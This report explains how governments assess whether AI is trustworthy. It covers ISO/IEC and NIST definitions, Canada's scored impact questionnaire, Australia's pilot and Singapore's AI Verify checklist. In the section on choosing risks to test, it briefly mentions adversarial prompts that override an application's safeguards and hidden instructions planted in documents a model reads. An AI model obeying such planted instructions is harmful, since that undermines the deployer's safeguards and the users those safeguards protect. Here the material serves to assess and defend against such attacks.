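# How governments test and assess whether AI is trustworthy

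## What trustworthy AI means and how it is assessed

AI is trustworthy when someone can show, with evidence, that it meets the expectations of the people who use it or are affected by it. Governments want this evidence because they buy AI systems for hospitals, tax offices and police forces, regulate the companies that sell them, and answer to the public when one fails. Producing and weighing the evidence is called assurance, and it includes testing software and reviewing documents, audits and certificates. Singapore, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all published methods for parts of this work, and they take much of their vocabulary from the older practice of checking ordinary products.

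### A definition that rests on expectations

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The document is a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, two bodies that write international technical standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint committee for information technology, an advisory group reached this wording by collecting existing work on the subject and identifying the common elements. The definition covers all information technology, and it applies to organisations and data as well as products.

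The word "verifiable" makes the term testable. ISO/IEC add in a note that verifiability includes measurability and proof by objective evidence, so a supplier's reputation is not enough. Suppose a hospital expects a triage tool to miss fewer than one urgent case in a hundred. Staff can check this by comparing the tool's output with past records. But they can't verify that the tool "respects patients" until someone specifies what would count as disrespect.

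The word "stakeholders'" makes trustworthiness depend on who is judging. A manager who wants shorter queues and a patient who wants to see a doctor may judge the same triage tool differently. Both may be right under this definition, and it contains no rule for choosing between them. ISO/IEC accept that different characteristics matter in different sectors and products. They give fifteen examples, from accountability to usability, but do not include fairness.

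### Three lists of principles

Lists written for AI do include fairness. An expert group presented seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), under the broader heading that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, lists seven characteristics in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. Singapore's *AI Verify Testing Framework* has eleven principles. It is a checklist from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. The table groups the items by the concern behind them, so broad items appear more than once. The last column gives the evidence that companies supply under Singapore's 2025 version.

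| Concern | EU: seven requirements | United States: seven characteristics | Singapore: eleven principles | Evidence in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working correctly and consistently | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Robustness; repeatability/reproducibility | Test for robustness; documents for both |
| Harm to people | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Safety | Test and documents |
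| Resistance to attack | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Security | Documents |
| Openness about the system | Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency | Documents |
| Reasons for an output | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Explainability | Test and documents |
| Privacy and data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Data governance | Documents |
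| Fair treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness | Test and documents |
| Someone answers for the system | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Documents |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate item | Human agency and oversight | Documents |
| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate item | Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Documents |

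The lists range from seven to eleven items mostly because they divide similar content differently. Singapore, for example, spreads what the EU group put under "technical robustness and safety" over four principles. NIST's list differs more in substance because it has no separate item for human oversight or for effects on society and the environment, although it discusses human intervention under safety. It also treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, so it emphasizes whether the system works more than the other two lists do.

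Lists of what makes AI trustworthy also change with politics, because the definition depends on someone's expectations and an election can change whose. In July 2025, after a change of administration, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST notes this directive at the head of the framework, which it is now revising.

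Singapore's framework has technical tests for only four of its eleven principles: explainability, safety, robustness and fairness. Some of the others can only be assessed through documents. Accountability, for example, depends on who answers for the system and to whom, which is a fact about the organisation that running the software cannot reveal. Other principles are assessed through documents even though parts of them can be measured. Engineers can measure whether a model gives the same output twice, or how much electricity it uses, and the company then files the result as a record. A test can also cover less than the name of its principle suggests. The explainability test, which applies only to traditional AI, calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output, but a rejected applicant would need more than that to understand the rejection.

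### The vocabulary of assessment

Before anyone can check an expectation, someone has to state it. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the general vocabulary for checking products, processes and organisations, a need or expectation becomes a "specified requirement" once somebody has stated it, and conformity assessment is the demonstration that an object fulfils such requirements. Four activities recur throughout the field:

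- Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by following a procedure.
- An audit gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements that the auditors know in advance. Its object can be a company's way of working as well as a product.
- Certification is a statement by an independent body that the object meets the requirements. When a company issues the statement about its own product, the term is "declaration".
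- Accreditation applies to the checkers. An authoritative body attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in specific kinds of work.

Buying a used car illustrates these terms. Measuring the braking distance is a test, and reviewing the garage's maintenance procedures and records is an audit. Issuing a roadworthiness certificate is certification, and an authority provides accreditation when it vouches for the test centre. A brake check by the seller is a first-party assessment. A check by a mechanic the buyer sends is a second-party assessment, because the buyer has an interest as a user. A check by a test centre that is independent of the seller and has no interest in using the car is a third-party assessment.

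The parties differ in their control over the assessment and their interest in the system. ISO/IEC class an internal audit as first-party even if an outside consultant carries it out, as long as the consultant acts on the company's behalf and under its control. They count government purchasing offices and regulators who protect consumers as second parties, since both represent users. A ministry is therefore a second party when it tests a chatbot before buying it, but a first party when it tests one it made itself. Developers usually know their system best and have the fullest access to it, while an independent tester has less reason to judge it favourably, so the labels do not rank quality.

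ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms claims about what has already happened, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The gap between the two is wide for AI. Analysts at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argue that datasets and models capture only historical patterns, however large they grow, so it is usually impossible to guarantee that a system in an open environment will never meet an input it handles badly. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, needs to know how it will behave in future, but test results only show how it behaved in the past.

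### Models, applications and agents

The right test depends on the kind of system. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a UK government blog post, introduces a shared testing framework for departments and explains that rule-based systems, predictive models and chatbots need different approaches. The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, adds agents to that list. A hospital could plausibly use all of the AI types below.

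A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a number or a label, such as the probability that a patient will miss an appointment. The hospital later learns who turned up, so testers can count the right and wrong predictions. But even these simple counts can mislead. The College of Policing, the UK's police training body, warns forces in *Validation and verification* not to use accuracy, the share of all predictions that prove correct, for tools that predict rare events. If one case in a thousand is dangerous, a model that never raises an alarm is 99.9 per cent accurate but misses every dangerous case.

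A language model generates text in response to other text, and there is often no single correct output to compare its answer with. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* attributes the difficulty of testing generative systems to the wide range of inputs they accept, the diversity of their outputs and the number of uses people find for them. A tester who asks a model to summarise a patient's notes, for example, may get ten different summaries, and someone has to judge which of them are acceptable.

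An application is a finished product built around one or more models, with its own instructions, data and filters. An example is a chatbot that answers patients' questions from a hospital's leaflets. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools and changing things outside itself. It might read a patient's message, look up free slots, cancel one appointment and book another. A patient may notice if the chatbot gives a wrong date, but an agent that cancels the wrong appointment has already lost the patient's slot.

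Much early testing concentrated on models, and developers still publish safety results for the model alone. Those results do not apply to the application built on it. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on a 2025 pilot that paired organisations running generative AI applications with outside testing firms, gives context and complexity as the two reasons. Context matters because standards differ by use, industry and culture. A healthcare application may have very little tolerance for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), whereas an internal staff helpdesk can tolerate more. Complexity matters because the application connects the model to existing data, processes and software, and each connection can fail.

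This was a belief the pilot started from, not one of its findings, but an example shows the reasoning. Suppose the hospital's model refuses every dangerous request and summarises documents faithfully. If the search component retrieves last year's leaflet on fasting before surgery, and the advice has since changed, the model will summarise the leaflet accurately and the patient will get the wrong instructions. A test of the model alone would not have checked the leaflet. Small failure rates also add up. If an answer depends on four components, each of which works 98 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others, all four work together only about 92 per cent of the time. Testing the model alone can also make the system look worse than it is, because a good filter may catch bad outputs that the test would count as failures.

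One response is to build tests around the particular use. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft of August 2026 that gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. Custom tests make results harder to compare, so two hospitals that each design their own will have trouble telling whose chatbot is better.

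### From a principle to a number

The central difficulty in any test, custom or standard, is choosing what to measure. For example, a welfare office that uses a predictive model to select claims for fraud checks may want to treat men and women fairly. It could require the model to flag the same share of each group, to be equally likely to flag honest claimants in both groups, or to make flags that are equally likely to be correct for men and women. Each is a reasonable definition of "fair", and a model can satisfy one while failing another. The AI Verify Foundation lists ten such measures for models that sort cases into classes and leaves the choice to the system's owner, who should consult the affected communities where feasible.

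More testing cannot settle who should bear a model's mistakes. In its framework, NIST leaves metrics and pass marks to human judgement and notes that analysis can show how large a trade-off is but not how to resolve it. It also warns that a system with balanced predictions across groups may still be unfair, for instance if disabled people cannot use it. Fairness is the clearest case, but assessing safety also requires someone to decide which harms to test for and how many failures are too many.

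By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that AI development mostly lacks what makes principles work in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a formal duty to put the patient's interests first, while companies owe their main duties to shareholders. Medicine has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. It has ethics committees and professional boards that turn general principles into decisions about particular cases. It can also take away a doctor's licence, whereas software developers generally don't need one.

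Mittelstadt argued that without those supports, agreement on a word like "fairness" hides disagreement about what to do. Fairness is an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people can hold incompatible versions of it rationally and in good faith. Consensus on the principle therefore does not justify the requirement an engineer derives from it, and each step in the derivation must be justified separately. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. That evidence comes from professions and companies in general, but nothing about AI firms suggests that they would be an exception.

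Testing frameworks are partly a response to this worry. When Singapore launched the first version of AI Verify in May 2022, its officials explained their reasoning in *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. They wrote that voluntary self-assessment was a start, but companies now needed to demonstrate responsible practice objectively and make their claims verifiable through technical tests and document checks. They also acknowledged that the framework set no ethical standards and did not guarantee that a system was free of risk or bias. Companies chose their own benchmarks and ran the tests themselves.

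Turning principles into measurements addresses one of Mittelstadt's complaints, the lack of methods for putting principles into practice, but leaves commercial incentives unchanged. It also runs into his warning that people will oversimplify hard ethical questions to make them computable. Still, measurements give outsiders something to challenge. A critic cannot check a company's bare claim that its model is fair, but if the company reports equal false-alarm rates for men and women, the critic can dispute both the figures and the decision to measure fairness that way. The critic may still lack the power to make the company act, a problem Mittelstadt's proposals address through binding accountability, independent audits, and licences for developers of high-risk systems.

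## Deciding how much assessment a system needs

Thorough assessment takes money and skilled staff, and few organisations can afford it for every AI system they use. Assessors therefore first sort systems by what could go wrong. A tool that suggests meeting times may need only a short written record, while one that decides who receives a disability benefit may need expert reviewers, tests on different groups of claimants and approval from senior officials. This sorting usually happens before any testing, so it depends heavily on what a system's owners know about it and are willing to write down.

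### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that turns their answers into a score, before they put an automated decision system into use. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. It applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that officials make under a legal power and that affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer, so a department must complete the questionnaire even if a person makes the final decision.

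Some questions are factual, such as whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it will keep learning in use, and who collected its training data. Others require judgement. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), staff rate the effect of a decision on people's rights, health and economic interests on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each rating. The mitigation questions include whether clients can challenge a decision, whether a log records each time an officer overrides the system, and whether the team consulted the people most affected.

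Each answer carries a weighted number of points. The risk points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation points to a score of at most 77. If a department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points (62 or more), it deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the impact level: Level I up to 25 per cent, Level II from 26 to 50, Level III from 51 to 75, and Level IV above 75.

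Suppose a department wants software to approve or refuse the clear-cut applications for a housing benefit and pass the rest to officers. The scores below are invented, but the maximum for each area is real.

| Area | Likely source of risk in this system | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Serves disadvantaged applicants and could attract fraud | 12 | 22 |
| System | An outside company built it | 8 | 17 |
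| Algorithm | Staff find its outputs hard to explain | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | A wrong refusal could cost someone a home | 31 | 52 |
| Data | It combines personal information from several sources | 31 | 55 |
| Total | | 96 | 169 |

A raw score of 96 is 57 per cent of the maximum, which is Level III. If the department earns 64 mitigation points (83 per cent), it deducts 14.4 from the raw score. That leaves 81.6, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the system would stay at Level III.

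Those three points matter because the level determines the department's duties. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Same as Level II | At least two experts, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal |
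| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A human must make it | A human must make it |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

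The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the changes. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

Under the 2023 duties, three mitigation points would therefore determine whether software may refuse someone a housing benefit without a human making the final decision. The deduction gives departments a reason to invest in safeguards, but it is the same size whichever safeguards they use to qualify. Good record-keeping and wide consultation can therefore lower the score of a system whose main problem is unrepresentative data.

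Adding up points can also hide a severe harm. A system with the maximum score for decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points out of 169. That is 36 per cent, or Level II, although the directive assigns very high, often irreversible impacts to Level IV. No real system would score zero on everything else, but the other areas count for a lot, and data alone carries more points than impact.

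Small differences in score matter in practice too. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system for managing employment insurance work had a raw score of 30 out of 126 under an older version of the tool. That is 24 per cent, so the system was at Level I and needed neither peer review nor public notice. Three more points would have moved it to Level II. In another Government of Canada result, a system earned 37 of 46 mitigation points, just over the 80 per cent mark, and its score fell from 54 to 46, though it would have been at Level II either way.

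### Legal categories

Legislators can avoid this scoring by listing the uses that always need close assessment, as the EU's AI Act does with its high-risk category. If the list includes housing-benefit decisions, the example system gets a full assessment no matter how many mitigation points it earns. Owners have less to judge, and a company can work out its duties before it builds anything.

The drawback of categories is that they are coarse. A simple calculator that applies published income limits and an opaque model trained on old decisions might both count as benefits systems, though the second can go wrong in many more ways. Legislators also have to foresee which uses matter, and owners can still argue that their system falls outside the list. A questionnaire picks up finer differences, but its score is somewhat less precise than it looks because it depends on a person's choice between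 answers like "moderate" and "high".

The two methods often work together. Canada uses a legal category to decide who fills in the questionnaire. A chatbot that only explains benefit rules to the public probably falls outside that category, even though a wrong answer could stop someone from applying. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* combine lists of systems that always or never need an assessment with a screening step for everything else. This seems better than either method alone, because owners have no discretion where the stakes are obvious, and the questionnaire still covers cases the lists' drafters did not foresee.

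### Australia's pilot

Australia tried a screening step on real projects. Its Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on technology, piloted a draft impact assessment tool from September to November 2024 with volunteers from 21 agencies. In the first three of the draft's eleven sections, an official described the AI system's purpose and expected benefits and rated its main risks. If every risk was low, a senior executive could approve the project and end the assessment there. If any risk was medium or high, the official went on to the other eight sections and documented how the agency would deal with it.

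The Digital Transformation Agency published the results in *Findings and recommendations* in November 2025. Close to two-thirds of survey respondents said the draft helped them find risks that their existing processes would have missed. Almost 90 per cent found the guidance helpful, and about 70 per cent of responses described the questions as clear.

The risk ratings caused the most trouble, and participants named them as particularly challenging in 43 per cent of survey responses. Officials had to answer open-ended questions about social, ethical, legal and reputational harm, some of it abstract or indirect. They also had to rate the risk that would remain after their planned safeguards, which meant judging the danger and the quality of the safeguards at once. People with a background in risk management or data generally coped, but participants said others "don't know what they don't know".

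Legal review was the other main burden. Lawyers wanted to know exactly what they were approving, and they usually needed at least several weeks. Some agencies would have had to hire outside lawyers. Some participants complained that parts of the draft duplicated checks they already made, although even large agencies with extensive processes found new risks by using it.

These results are most informative about the first three sections. Most participants assessed only simple, low-risk uses, so many assessments ended at the screening step, and only a handful involved systems already in operation. The survey was small and incomplete, and it measured whether officials found the draft useful, not whether their ratings were right.

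The agency planned a revised tool that would address the problems with legal review and give officials clearer questions, more objective criteria and more guidance for rating inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) announced that the new version would be easier to use and more flexible, and would be called an "AI impact assessment tool" instead of an "AI assurance framework". The new name was meant to make clear that the tool adds to an agency's existing risk management and does not replace it.

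### Choosing which risks to test

A level or category determines how closely to examine a system, but the assessor also needs to know what to look for. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers voluntary guidance on this for applications built on large language models (LLMs). Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five common risks: inaccuracy, including hallucination; bias in decisions; undesirable content; leaks of sensitive data; and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to override an application's safety mechanisms.

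A company can start from a comprehensive risk framework and rate every item, which is more reassuring when the stakes are high. Starting from what matters to the deployer and the people affected is often faster, but the company may have to justify its choices later. Either way, the company works out how people will commonly use the application, checks which of the five risks apply to each use, and decides which are serious enough to matter.

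IMDA illustrates the method with a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice. A summary could leave out key information or include a condition the patient never had. When giving triage advice, the chatbot could misinterpret symptoms and suggest the wrong treatment, or systematically recommend a lower level of care for some groups. Inaccuracy and bias are therefore the main concerns. Data leakage and adversarial prompts may matter less because the tool is internal and the public cannot type into it.

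That reasoning depends on how the hospital sets up the tool. An employee might still see records they have no right to see, and an outside document might contain hidden instructions to the model. IMDA recommends a simple test with a small set of inputs even for risks that seem minor, such as leaks from internal tools.

For companies that want a more formal rating, IMDA lists factors under two headings:

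- Severity depends on whether the field is high-stakes, who could be hurt (including people who never use the application, and vulnerable groups such as children), whether outsiders can use it, and whether it connects to other systems through which a failure could spread.
- Likelihood rises when nobody meaningfully checks the outputs, or when there are too many to check properly. It also rises when users can type anything they like, when tasks are complex, and when developers have fine-tuned the model (trained it further for their purpose), which can weaken its safeguards. The model developer's own test results are further evidence.

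The medical chatbot's potential harm is severe because patients bear the consequences of its mistakes, even though staff use it. Harm is less likely if a doctor checks every summary against the patient's file, but review by a doctor with eighty summaries to approve in a morning may not reduce the risk.

The same method produced a different result for CREX, a startup whose platform estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills. Inaccuracy again ranked first, because wrong figures would ruin the reports. But CREX also had to worry about people manipulating the system into reporting zero emissions, and about leaks of its customers' data.

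Once a company has chosen which risks to test, IMDA advises it to test more thoroughly where the stakes are higher. The company can cover more topics and kinds of user, repeat tests to see whether the answers change, and look at the worst score as well as the average. If it cannot repeat everything, it can run the full set once and repeat only the inputs that gave borderline results. IMDA provides no formula for the ratings, so two companies could apply the same factors to similar chatbots and plan very different amounts of testing.

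### Low ratings, vague questions and late assessments

Owners have a reason to rate their own systems low, since a low rating saves them work. A low rating can also exempt a system from the review that would have caught the mistake. In Canada, peer review begins only at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, so no expert has to look at a system that its owners have wrongly placed at Level I. Australia's draft had a similar weakness. A team that trusted its safeguards could count them when rating risk, rate every risk as low, and skip the sections that would have required it to describe those safeguards in detail. Rating inherent risk should help, although Canada's 15 per cent deduction still lets safeguards lower a system's level.

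Canada's main defences are fixing how much each answer counts, which owners cannot change, and publishing the final results. Owners must also be ready to produce evidence on request. However, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat works against these defences by telling staff who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it means that not knowing the answer can lower the risk score. The 2025 wording partly avoids the problem by offering "unsure" as an answer to some questions, including whether the training data represent the people the system serves, and by making staff explain why they are unsure.

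New Zealand separates the roles more clearly. data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Impact Assessment (AIA) Questionnaire* has a decision maker review a short threshold assessment and then direct the team to complete the full questionnaire. Singapore's Starter Kit is voluntary, so no one checks whether a company has played down a risk unless the company invites a check. CREX did so when it worked with IMDA and the consultancy Deloitte.

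Vague questions can produce low ratings even from honest owners. Canada's four-step impact scale has this problem. The written explanations let readers dispute a rating, but they don't ensure that two departments use "moderate" in the same way. The Starter Kit handles vagueness better because it starts from particular uses. "Could this summary leave out an allergy?" is much easier to answer than "Could this system cause social harm?" Canada and New Zealand also advise involving people with different expertise, which was one of the lessons of the Australian pilot.

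An assessment done after the decision to deploy can do little more than record that decision. Canadian departments should complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before the system goes live. Many questions change from "will you" to "have you" in the second round, so a department that promised to test for bias must have done so by then. Staff also state whether they considered a process without automation, which is worth asking only while the answer could still change the plan. However, the binding duty in the 2023 directive is to publish the final results before launch, which a department could do after the system is built and paid for. The Starter Kit is mainly for finished applications, so a hospital might discover only at that stage that its chatbot should never have given triage advice. IMDA does suggest using the same considerations earlier in development.

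Ratings also go out of date. Canadian departments must review theirs on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. If the hospital opened its internal chatbot to patients, for example, data leakage and adversarial prompts would no longer be minor risks, and the original choice of tests would be wrong.

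## Turning principles into checks: Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework

Once an organisation knows how closely to examine a system, it has to turn principles like transparency and safety into questions its staff can answer. Singapore's voluntary AI Verify Testing Framework does this with a public checklist of 112 items. It covers generative AI and what Singapore calls traditional AI, mainly predictive models.

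### From design paper to checklist

In July 2021, Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), proposed a framework in *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*. It had five components: definitions of the principles, testable criteria, a process for testing each criterion, metrics, and thresholds (acceptable values for the metrics). PDPC conceded that thresholds often did not exist because the technology was young and changing fast, and hoped to develop them in later versions.

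The government launched a pilot version in May 2022. By then, ten companies, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had tested it or given feedback, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022). The pilot had eleven principles instead of PDPC's twelve because repeatability and reproducibility had been merged. It could not yet assess three of them (security, data governance, and inclusive growth and well-being), according to *AI Verify* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank.

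In June 2023 Singapore made the framework and its software open source and created the AI Verify Foundation to develop them. The foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the software could not test generative AI. The current version of the framework, released on 29 May 2025, also covers generative AI.

### How a check works

Each principle is divided into one or more outcomes, and each outcome into one or more processes, each with the evidence that would prove it. Under transparency, for example, outcome 1.5 is that end users hear about incidents. Process 1.5.1 is to have a procedure for telling them, and the evidence is a communication plan. The three digits in 1.5.1 identify the principle, the outcome and the process.

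For each process, the company answers Yes, No or Not Applicable. The AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* defines Yes as "implemented with documentary evidence", so a company that did the work but kept no record should not answer Yes. A company that answers Yes can then describe how it carried out the process or where the evidence is, and one that answers No or Not Applicable can give its reasons.

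The elaboration often matters more than the answer, because many items cover several tasks. Item 9.5.4, on managing incidents, covers reporting problems, verifying information about them, checking that the response team has the right skills, and measuring how quickly the company acts on recommendations. A company that does half of this can't accurately answer Yes or No, and a customer could learn more from a well-explained No than from an unexplained Yes.

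### Four checks in detail

Item 1.1.2 requires a company to tell relevant stakeholders that its products or services use AI. A copy of the message, such as an email to customers or a notice on a booking page, is enough evidence. A hospital could put the notice on page nine of its terms of use and truthfully answer Yes, though few patients would read it. The hospital also decides who counts as relevant, so it might tell the doctors who use a tool but not the patients whose records the tool processes. Item 1.1.3, which applies only to generative AI, is more demanding. It suggests interviewing or observing test users to find out what they believe about the system, which could reveal that nobody reads the notice.

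Item 2.1.1, the explainability test for traditional AI, measures how much each input feature contributes to the output. The evidence is a record of the results. For a hospital model that predicts missed appointments, the results might show that past absences matter most, followed by the patient's postcode. The postcode could be a proxy for income or ethnicity, so the hospital should probably investigate. But the item is complete once the hospital has done the analysis, regardless of the results.

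Item 3.6.1 tests repeatability. The company gives the system the same input several times, checks that the outputs stay within limits the owner accepts, and records the assessment as evidence. The item measures consistency, not correctness, so a chatbot that gives the same wrong advice every time would pass. The framework also does not specify the number of repetitions. If a chatbot gives an inconsistent answer to a question one time in twenty, ten independent repetitions will miss it about 60 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 10). Even if the test finds the inconsistent answer, an owner who sets wide limits could accept it.

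Item 3.10.1, again only for traditional AI, deals with retraining. Developers often retrain a model on newer data, and the assumptions behind the first version may no longer hold. The company records how input features and outputs are distributed in each training run, so that it can spot a change. The AI Verify Foundation suggests two measures, among others:

- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30 per cent of patients in the old data were under 40 and 50 per cent are in the new data, the gap at that age is 0.20, so the K-S statistic is at least 0.20.
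- Kullback–Leibler (K-L) divergence adds up p × ln(p/q) over all groups, where p is a group's share of the new data and q is its share of the old. With the same two age groups, the result is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7), or about 0.09. Identical distributions would give zero.

Neither number shows whether the change matters, and the framework sets no cut-off. The measures can also miss problems. If both the old and new data leave out patients without a phone, the two distributions will match, but the model will still be unreliable for those patients. Checking features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine, for instance if the elderly patients now live far from the hospital and the young ones nearby. The framework requires evidence that the company has established a strategy for such comparisons, so the company could arguably answer Yes before comparing any data.

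### Few of the checks are technical tests

The table counts the items in the 2025 document and compares them with the 85 process checks in the earlier version.

| Principle | Process checks, earlier version | Process checks, 2025 | Technical tests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 13 | 0 |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeatability/reproducibility | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety | 9 | 16 | 1 |
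| Security | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Robustness | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Fairness | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Data governance | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Accountability | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Inclusive growth and well-being | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 85 | 107 | 5 |

Only five of the 112 items, or about 4 per cent, are technical tests, and no single type of system needs all five. Traditional AI needs tests of feature contributions, robustness and fairness. Generative AI needs tests of safety, robustness and harm to particular groups. Either way, the maximum is three. (The AI Verify Foundation also has an interactive checklist on its website, with 106 checks divided differently among the principles, and does not explain the discrepancy.)

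The framework involves somewhat more measurement than these figures show. Another 22 items, including 3.6.1 and 3.10.1, call for "internal documentation of physical testing". Some require the company to measure something and file the result, while others, such as keeping track of code versions, are not tests in the usual sense.

Most of the growth since the earlier version is in safety and accountability. New material covers harmful content, the origin of AI-generated images and text, and the responsibilities of outside suppliers. The fairness items on naming sensitive characteristics and consulting affected communities about how to define fairness apply only to traditional AI, although a chatbot can also treat groups differently. A broader item on outside feedback partly fills this gap by referring to that consultation.

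### No pass mark and no certificate

AI Verify helps organisations back up claims that they choose themselves. *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, a set of official slides from 2023, explains that AI Verify does not define "pass/fail" or certify that systems meet standards.

One reason AI Verify has no national pass mark is the lack of agreed thresholds, which PDPC described in 2021. Thresholds were one of five planned components, but the framework now has only the other four (principle, outcome, process and evidence). In the 2025 safety test, the company's own product managers, risk staff and other stakeholders decide whether a score is acceptable. The government also favours voluntary adoption and says in the slides that it is "premature to impose hard regulations" on a young technology. A national pass mark would also be hard to set for a checklist that covers both hotel chatbots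 and cancer screening.

The company does get a summary report, which the AI Verify Foundation recommends using to find weaknesses, demonstrate responsible practice and build trust with stakeholders. For each principle, the company can add a short justification in its own words. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the report in the first version recorded whether the specified documents existed. A hospital choosing between two suppliers could use such reports to see whether each has an incident plan, but it would have to ask for the plan itself to judge its quality.

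### Matching the checklist to American guidance

The governments of Singapore and the United States have published crosswalks, tables that match the items of one framework with those of another, to help companies that sell in both countries avoid doing the same work twice. The first, from NIST (2023), matches AI Verify with the broad categories of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The second, from NIST (2025), matches it with individual actions in the Generative AI Profile, a companion document on the risks of generative AI. For example, the action on being able to deactivate a generative system corresponds to AI Verify's item 9.4.1, which calls for a manual on switching a model off safely.

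The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* that the 2023 crosswalk is not one-to-one, because NIST's document is about managing risk and Singapore's is about testing a system and the practices around it. The 2023 crosswalk also left out the technical tests, for which NIST had no equivalent toolkit. The 2025 crosswalk includes the three tests that apply to generative AI.

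In the 2025 crosswalk, item 9.10.1, on collecting feedback from people outside the company, is matched to 19 NIST actions. An American customer can use a Yes on that item to find evidence, but it hardly proves that the company has carried out all 19. The crosswalk includes no items on repeatability or reproducibility, so a company that follows only the matched items would skip the repetition check. It does include the two fairness items that Singapore labels as only for traditional AI, so a chatbot developer who follows those labels could miss something in NIST's framework.

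Crosswalks also go out of date. The 2023 table refers to reproducibility items 3.13 and 3.14, but the current list ends at 3.12. It also cites a set of "organisational considerations" that is no longer a separate part of the checklist. A company that used the old table with the new checklist would look up the wrong items.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* names IMDA as the provider of the 2025 crosswalk table and explains that NIST staff review submissions before posting them. The staff review the table but not any company's answers, so a crosswalk is not an approval. It does let a company reuse its documents, which probably saves a good deal of work even where the match is imperfect.

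### European checklists and German grades

The European Commission's expert group published its own checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI), in July 2020. It turns the group's seven requirements into questions for a company's staff to work through together, and it recommends that they first assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. Singapore's list has clear similarities to it. One ALTAI question is whether low accuracy could have critical, adversarial or damaging consequences, and Singapore's outcome 6.3 uses the same three adjectives.

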